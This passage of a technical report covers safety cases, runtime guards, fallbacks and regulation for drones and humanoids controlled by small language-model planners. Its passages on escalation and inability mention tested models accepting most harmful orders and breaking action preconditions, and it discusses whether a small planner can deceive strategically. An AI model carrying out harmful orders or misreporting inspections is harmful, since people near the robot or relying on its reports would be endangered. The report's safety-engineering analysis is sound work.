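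Even getting a confidence figure is awkward for a planner that writes text. If each of a plan's 79 tokens has a probability of 99%, the whole text has a probability of only 45%, although many other wordings may be equally correct. It is more practical to have the model choose from a list of actions. The team can then record the model's confidence in each choice and compare it with the results. As in the other tests, the team has to use the final quantized model and include changed conditions.

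### Choosing a fallback

When a layer rejects the model's output, the robot needs a fallback action. A drone can usually hover, but with 10% of its charge left, the illustrative drone could do so for less than two and a half minutes. Hovering therefore needs a time limit, after which the drone lands at a place the team chose beforehand. The time limit would also end the deadlocks in the barrier tests. If the drone has lost its position estimate, it may drift while trying to hover, so an immediate slow descent can be safer.

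Industrial machines often have an emergency stop that cuts the power. Cutting the power to a standing humanoid can make it fall and injure someone. If a humanoid 1.7 m tall fell like a rigid rod, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. The software fallback, which doesn't need a language model, should stop the task but keep the balance controller running. It should bring both feet to the ground, put down any load, and then kneel or sit if the problem persists.

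If the power fails completely, software can't stop a humanoid robot from falling. A separate battery for the balance controller won't keep the robot upright unless that battery can also drive the leg motors. People should therefore stay at least the robot's height away from it, or the robot should work sitting or on wheels. Keeping that distance is difficult when a humanoid guides visitors around a showroom.

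### Handing a hard case to a larger model

A robot with a network link can query a larger model when its own model's output is uncertain. Podolinsky and colleagues propose, as future work, using their detector to trigger calls to a language model in the cloud. In their demonstrations, the detector paused the VLA, a correction moved the gripper towards the right place, and the VLA then finished the task. They show individual examples and report no success rate for the corrections.

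A robot has to put itself in a safe state before it asks a remote model for help. Gemini 3.7 Flash took 3.5 seconds per step in the drone tests described earlier, and a drone flying at 5 m/s covers 17.5 m in that time. The drone should therefore brake to a hover, then send its question with a deadline for the answer. If the deadline passes, the onboard fallback takes over and the drone ignores any late reply, since the scene may have changed.

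The larger model's answer must pass through the same verifier and motion limits, because frontier models broke action preconditions in most of their SLoSa plans and carried out many harmful orders when they controlled a robot arm.

The robot can also ask for help surprisingly often. In the example with 100 tasks, it would ask 24 times, 18 of them unnecessarily, and would never ask about the four failures that the detector missed. Hard cases may also coincide with poor connections. A basement, for example, can have bad light, unfamiliar clutter and weak Wi-Fi. A team therefore can't use the network's average uptime to estimate how often help will be available, and has to show that the robot is safe when every request goes unanswered.

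### Fitting the guard into the same budget

Most of these guards need very little computing:

| Guard | Extra time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Raghunathan's arm filter | at most 2.2 ms in 99% of steps | laptop processor |
| Liu and colleagues' drone filter | under 4 ms per step | Jetson Orin NX |
| Podolinsky and colleagues' detector | 0.9 ms per step | four processor threads |
| VLA-FAIL | 1–3 ms per action chunk | RTX 5090 graphics card |
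| VLPSA's filter and map calculation | about 8.5 ms per update | RTX 4090 graphics card |

Recognising a hazard can take far more energy than avoiding it. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter and tracker use about 0.45 joules per action chunk, compared with 7.86 for the VLA. Naming and locating the object at the start takes about 71 joules, as much as the VLA uses for nine chunks. VLPSA's real robot used two LiDARs and two stereo cameras, which would be a heavy load for a small drone.

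Memory is rarely the obstacle to adding a guard. Podolinsky and colleagues' detector takes up 26.5 MB. One of the clearer safety advantages of a very small model is that it leaves more memory for guards that use cameras. On the 8 GB board from the budget example, a 4-bit model of IronLLM's size would leave ample room for them, while Qwen3-4B would leave about 0.6 GB.

A guard is harder to make independent of the model when both run on the same board, because they share a power supply, memory and cooling. The delays from shared memory that Grover and colleagues describe can also make the guard's answer arrive too late. A filter that takes 2 ms on an idle processor may take longer when the model is running at full load on a hot board, and it still has to meet its deadline.

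Nesti and colleagues separated the rover's guard from its neural networks with a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The guard had its own memory, its own connections to the LiDAR and motors, and no internet access. A round trip of data between the two sides took 10 microseconds or less in over 99% of cases. The isolation took up two of the board's four processor cores and required much more setup work. The neural networks were small enough to run without a graphics processor. A language model would normally need one, and the researchers warn that graphics processors make response times less predictable.

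Even perfectly isolated programs can fail together if they share a sensor. The rover's network and its guard relied on the same LiDAR, and on Agarwal and Raghunathan's real arm, one external camera supplied both the VLA and the filter. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) goes further and uses the VLA's own attention to guide the filter. This reuses what the VLA has already computed, but if the VLA overlooks a glass, the filter may overlook it too. A duplicate computer can have the same design fault as the original, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or sensors.

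As a rough example, suppose the model gives a dangerous command in one task out of 100, and the guard misses one in 100 of those commands. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through in one task out of 10,000. If a shared fault, such as glare that blinds the only camera, also makes both fail in one task out of 1,000, dangerous commands get through about 11 times as often. Making the guard's program more accurate would hardly reduce that rate.

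On a drone, the separate autopilot board can serve as an inexpensive backup to the safety filter. In the flights by Liu and colleagues, the filter ran on the Jetson and the autopilot carried out its commands, so the filter would stop if the Jetson froze. An autopilot can be set to brake and land when no valid command arrives for, say, 100 ms, but it won't avoid obstacles on the way down unless it has its own sensor.

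Teams can look for shared faults by causing failures on purpose. They can cover the camera, freeze the model's program, fill the memory, delay the distance readings and disconnect the network, first one at a time and then in pairs. A humanoid should hang from a safety frame during the first tests. For each test, teams should record whether the robot reached a safe state and how far it moved before then.

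## Building the safety case under current rules

A safety case is meant to show that a robot is safe for a stated use. It consists of claims, evidence and an argument connecting them, so test results alone are not enough. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the safety filter stops the drone before it reaches a person". The evidence might be 300 staged approaches to a dummy without a collision. The argument is the explanation of why those approaches support the claim, for instance that they covered the speeds, lighting and loads of the real job and used the same software and board. A critical reviewer will usually start with the argument, because 300 collision-free approaches in the shade are weak evidence that the filter works in glare.

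### An inspection drone on a closed site

Suppose the illustrative 2 kg drone from the budget calculations, with its 200 g computer, photographs roofs and steelwork on a fenced building site after the day shift has gone home. A text-only planner with 0.6 billion parameters turns the site manager's orders into lists of steps. A verifier checks each list, a safety filter limits the drone's movements, and a separate autopilot board keeps it inside the fence. A pilot stands by with a radio that can make the drone land.

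The top claim could be: "On this site, at no more than 5 m/s and with nobody meant to be inside the fence, the drone injures someone on fewer than one flight in 50,000." At ten flights a day, that is about one injury in 14 years. The figure is invented, and a real team would have to justify its own. The team then splits the claim by hazard and marks where the support for each branch comes from:

| Hazard | Model | Guard | Limits on use |
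|---|---|---|---|
| flies into a person | some: few dangerous plans | main: the filter brakes | main: fence and locked gate |
| falls on a person | none | some: the verifier rejects plans that would drain the battery | main: nobody under the flight path |
| leaves the site | none | main: boundary in the autopilot | some: routes stay well inside the fence |
| carries out an order it should refuse | some: refuses orders that no rule covers | main: the verifier's rules | some: only the site manager gives orders |
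| reports a cracked beam as sound | none | none | main: an engineer examines every photograph |

The risk of a false report about the cracked beam is easy to forget because the flight itself goes normally. No motion filter checks whether a report is true, so if the engineer stops examining the photographs, that branch of the safety case has no support.

For the collision branch, the team allows half of the total risk, or 10 injuries per million flights. Test records give it three upper bounds. The planner sends the drone somewhere a person could be standing on at most one flight in 100, the filter misses at most one such approach in 100, and someone is inside the fence on at most one flight in 50:

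1/100 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 2 per million flights

If each of the three figures is a 95% bound, all three hold together with at least 85% confidence. But multiplying them leaves out shared faults, which can erase the apparent margin. If glare hides people from both the planner's camera software and the filter on one flight in 1,000, that adds 1/1,000 × 1/50, or 20 per million, and the branch fails.

A second sensor could repair it, but the team would have to show that the shared fault occurs on fewer than one flight in 2,500, which takes about 7,500 flights without that fault. Locking the gate takes fewer flights to justify. If someone is inside on at most one flight in 200, the total falls to 5.5 per million, and the team can support the one-in-200 figure with 600 recorded flights over an empty site. Limits on use are often the easiest part of a safety case to prove, but they make the robot less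 useful and fail when people ignore them, for example by walking in to look at a drone that is behaving oddly.

### "Too small to cause serious harm"

Developers may be tempted to replace much of this work with an argument from inability. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) lists inability among four ways to argue that an advanced AI system won't cause a catastrophe. The developer argues that the system couldn't cause one even if it, or someone using it, tried to, and supports this by trying hard to draw out dangerous skills in tests.

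The safety case for a 0.6-billion-parameter planner may well be able to argue that the model lacks the specialist knowledge to help someone do harm, such as make a weapon. It may also be able to argue that the model can't deceive strategically, though the evidence for this is indirect. Both abilities still need to be tested in the final model, because fine-tuning can add skills that the original lacked.

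Neither kind of ability is needed to injure someone. At 5 m/s, the drone's energy is:

½ × 2.2 kg × (5 m/s)² = 27.5 J

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses injury limits equivalent to about 15 J and 34 J for two categories of drone that may fly over people. The example drone's kinetic energy does not depend directly on the number of parameters in its language model. It exceeds the lower limit at the drone's normal speed and could reach about 650 J if the drone fell from 30 m.

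A lack of ability can cause these accidents. A planner may fail to connect "the crew is on the east roof" with a route over the east roof. Qwen3.5-2B accepted most of the harmful orders in image sequences and was more dangerous in that respect than the related 4-billion-parameter model.

The argument that a planner is unable to do something dangerous is more convincing when it rests on the planner's interface. If the planner can choose only from a fixed list of actions, and none of them releases a load or turns off the filter, the planner can't do either, whatever it writes. The evidence is a review of the short conventional program that enforces the list. The argument works equally well for a planner with 8 billion parameters, so it belongs under "guard" in the table and is not evidence that a smaller model is safer.

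### Rules for the drone

Neither the EU nor the US has finished its rules for a planner like this one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular parts of aviation. EASA lists drone manufacturers among those affected in its terms of reference for the work.

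EASA's proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). At Level 2, the AI can make decisions and act under human oversight. The example drone is probably at Level 2 when a pilot is standing by. If it continues its task after the pilot's radio link fails, it looks more like Level 3, where people intervene little or not at all in real time.

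EASA (2026) addressed Level 3 in a June draft concept paper that also adds reinforcement learning. IronLLM's final training included rewards for checked results, so the first proposal may not settle every question about a planner built on it. Making the drone land when the pilot's link fails would at least keep it closer to Level 2. The drone could still operate without a server, because the pilot's radio is a separate link.

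In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sets out the evidence it expects for a learned component, including requirements, robustness tests, monitoring in service and configuration control (tracking which version is in use). The applicant must also explain how it selected the data and whether they are representative, because EASA holds that a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and the learning process.

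This is difficult for a team that starts from somebody else's model. Yang and colleagues describe IronLLM's training data by type, and they kept expanding and refining the collection during development. A drone builder can document its own fine-tuning data, but not the 6.2 trillion tokens the model was trained on before that. It would have to rely on the guards and on tests of the finished planner. It should ask the authority early whether that is enough, and EASA recommends early, non-binding talks for this kind of question.

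In the same paper, EASA says that AI tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". This principle covers tools that aviation organisations use in their work, and the paper doesn't extend it to a planner on board an aircraft. A plan verifier also checks a plan only against the rules and facts it has, so it doesn't fully verify the plan.

In the US, the requirements depend first on whether the pilot can see the drone. Under the current rules, Part 107, most commercial drones need an individual waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. A drone on a small site may not need one if the pilot can keep it in sight. The proposed Part 108 would make flights beyond visual line of sight routine below 400 feet and from access-controlled sites with FAA-approved boundaries, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New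 BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*.

The FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final Part 108 rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was still there on 3 December. Under the proposal, manufacturers would declare that their drones meet standards the FAA has accepted, so detailed requirements for a learned planner would probably come from those standards. A team planning a product for 2027 should treat every detail of Part 108 as provisional until the final text appears.

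The standard that best fits the example is ASTM F3269, a voluntary industry standard on runtime assurance. Its 2021 edition describes an arrangement much like the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor, a switch and a simpler recovery function surround a complex function that engineers can't assure by the usual methods. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function have to meet the level of assurance that the risk requires, but the complex function doesn't. The standard therefore has many requirements for the filter and the autopilot but very few for how a planner learned. It can support the table's rows on collisions and leaving the site, but it doesn't help with the cracked beam.

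### Rules for a humanoid

Several standards would partly cover a humanoid on the same site, but none would cover it fully. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and their integration into a workplace. It sets reliability requirements for safety functions such as protective stops, which in practice favours simple, conventional controls over a language model. But BSI, the British standards body, says in its case for a new standard that the two parts of ISO 10218 don't address the risks of a robot that moves around.

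That new standard is ISO 25785-1, on robots that need active control to keep their balance and could become unstable without power. ISO lists it as a committee draft, so the requirements can still change. DIN, the German standards body, began a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a European standard. The published scope doesn't mention machine learning and covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. That would fit the fenced site but not the showrooms where XPeng plans to use IRON first. For robots outside industry, ISO points to other standards such as ISO 13482. A second part, on integrating these robots into a particular application, is still to come.

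Standards have lagged behind the technology more generally. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, with much less work on standards or cybersecurity.

In the EU, the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function, if their behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". It isn't obvious whether this covers a model whose parameters stay fixed after delivery. Manufacturers can avoid the question by using conventional programs for safety functions, such as stopping for a person. The regulation also requires the control system of a self-evolving machine to keep it within its defined task and movement space. Compliance with this requirement is easier to show for a guard with fixed limits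 than for a planner that accepts free text.

China is in the early stages of moving towards compulsory rules. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including methods for testing capabilities. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that on 2 December the industry ministry announced a consultation on projects to write compulsory standards for ethical design, electrical safety and mechanical safety, among others. The ethics standard would require each robot to carry a unique code that nobody can alter. The consultation runs until 9 December and is about whether to start these projects, so IRON's makers don't yet have the final requirements to design for.

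### The EU AI Act and functional safety

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body for workplace safety in standardisation, gives these dates and explains that the AI requirements for machinery will fall solely under the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has to write them in a separate legal act. The law firm Taylor Wessing expected that act by August 2028 in *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), its analysis of the political deal in May. A humanoid sold in early 2027 will therefore be subject to the Machinery Regulation first and to its more detailed AI requirements later.

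The EU AI Act lists civil aviation law, including the law on unmanned aircraft, among the product laws to which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. EASA's proposal is meant to turn the Act's high-risk requirements into aviation rules, so the proposal matters more to the example drone than the Act does.

Whether the planner counts as high-risk depends partly on whether it is a safety component. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new definition, which includes any component whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". AI used solely for convenience or user assistance doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. It would be safer for a builder to assume that the planner is a safety component. The builder could argue that the planner is harmless because the filter catches its mistakes, but the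 filter in the worked example misses up to one dangerous approach in 100.

Engineers have a similar debate about functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, in 2024, and have been developing a follow-up specification, TS 22440. A team should check which parts have been published before citing them. TR 5469 separates AI that performs a safety function from AI that only affects one indirectly, for instance by making it act more often. The example planner affects the filter indirectly, because each dangerous plan is another demand on it. If a new version of the planner makes twice as many dangerous plans, the collision risk from independent failures doubles even though the filter hasn't changed.

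### Why laws on large models miss the planner

Several laws define the most powerful AI models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. At six operations per parameter per token, IronLLM's pretraining took about 2.4 × 10²², and the later training on long texts added only about 1%. The thresholds are much higher:

| Rule | Threshold in operations | Times IronLLM's total | Treatment of distillation |
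|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines: sign of a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 4 | counts making synthetic data and fine-tuning |
| EU AI Act: presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 410 | the same |
| California's SB 53: frontier model | 10²⁶ | 4,100 | counts later fine-tuning of an existing model; doesn't mention distillation into a new one |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶, costing over $100 million | 4,100 | also covered models distilled from a frontier model for over $5 million |

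New York has since amended its act, so the last row is mainly useful as an example of a law that named distillation. That clause would not have covered IronLLM anyway, because IronLLM's teachers were specialist copies of itself. Its pretraining also took only nine days on 256 processors, or about 55,000 processor-hours, which would have cost $110,000 at an assumed $2 per hour.

Distillation could push a small model over the lowest EU threshold, 10²³ operations. Suppose a teacher that uses a trillion parameters for every token writes training text for a model like IronLLM. Each token takes about two trillion operations, so 38 billion tokens would bring the student's total to 10²³, and about five trillion would bring it to 10²⁵. This assumes that the operations used to write the text count but those used to train the teacher don't. The AI Act's explanatory text mentions synthetic data but not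 the teacher's training. If that training counted too, almost any student of a frontier model would pass the threshold.

California's wording adds the compute used in the original training run to that of any later modification, so a frontier model pruned to a tenth of its size would probably keep its full compute count. Oddly, a new model of the same size, distilled from the same original, might start its count near zero.

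Robot models of the sizes now in use are far below the upper thresholds. At IronLLM's ratio of tokens to parameters, a model would need about 13 billion parameters to reach 10²⁵ operations and 42 billion to reach 10²⁶. Lowering the thresholds would be a poor way to protect people near robots, because California's law concerns catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, while a drone accident usually harms one or two. Product and aviation laws are better suited to such accidents, but their requirements for learned components aren't finished yet.

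### Changes that reopen the case

A safety case covers one configuration, so every piece of evidence should be labelled with the exact model file, software versions and board that produced it. When something changes, the team can look up which branches of the case depended on the old version. In the table below, an adapter is a small set of added parameters that a developer trains for a new task while the original parameters stay fixed.

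| Change | Evidence that normally still holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| new quantization | verifier's rules, site boundary, gate records | all tests of plans, orders and refusals, with the new file |
| retrained adapter | the same | the same tests, including the tasks the adapter wasn't meant to change |
| different chip | written rules, gate records | timing and heat for every program, and a comparison of individual answers |
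| moved or replaced camera | gate records, text-only refusal tests | scene descriptions and staged approaches to a dummy |
| new site | bench tests of the hardware | the top claim, the hazard list and all limits on use |

Each of these changes is more than a maintenance update. Changing only the chip can alter a model's answers, as it did for LFM2 2.6B. A board chosen for its speed with language models may also process the filter's distance readings more slowly. Grover and colleagues explain that hardware built for dense calculations handles sparse LiDAR data inefficiently. Replacing IronLLM with its Light variant would be a change of model, even though the name and size are almost the same.

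The amount of retraining is a poor guide to the size of the risk. Fine-tuning IronLLM on 10 million tokens would take about 1/620,000 of the operations used in its pretraining. Similarly little training taught Cosmos3-Edge to declare arrival but ruined its ability to command other drones.

A team that expects many updates can arrange the case so that less of it depends on the planner. It can assume that the planner sends the drone towards a person on every flight when someone is there. With the gate locked, the filter must then miss no more than one approach in 500. Showing that takes about 1,500 staged approaches in a realistic mix of light and weather, or 25 hours at one a minute. The original argument needs 300 clean flights for every new version of the planner, or 100 hours at 20 minutes each.

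This works only if there is one dangerous approach per flight. With ten, the team would need about 15,000 staged approaches. The drone should therefore land after the filter's first serious intervention instead of having the planner try again. A better motion filter doesn't help with the branches on unsafe orders and false reports, so the team has to repeat the tests for those branches after each update.

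Under the Machinery Regulation, a change made by digital means counts as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't plan for it, it creates or increases a risk, and the machine needs new protective measures as a result. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part it affects. A customer who loads a different planner into a humanoid could therefore take on those duties. The manufacturer can reduce the uncertainty by stating in advance which updates it allows and which tests each must pass.

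A safety case can also go out of date even if nobody changes the system. Grover and colleagues describe how sensor calibration, position estimates and clocks drift over long deployments. If the drone's distance readings gradually become half a metre too long, the filter will brake half a metre too late. The case therefore needs to specify how many flight hours can pass before the team recalibrates the sensors and repeats a sample of the staged approaches.
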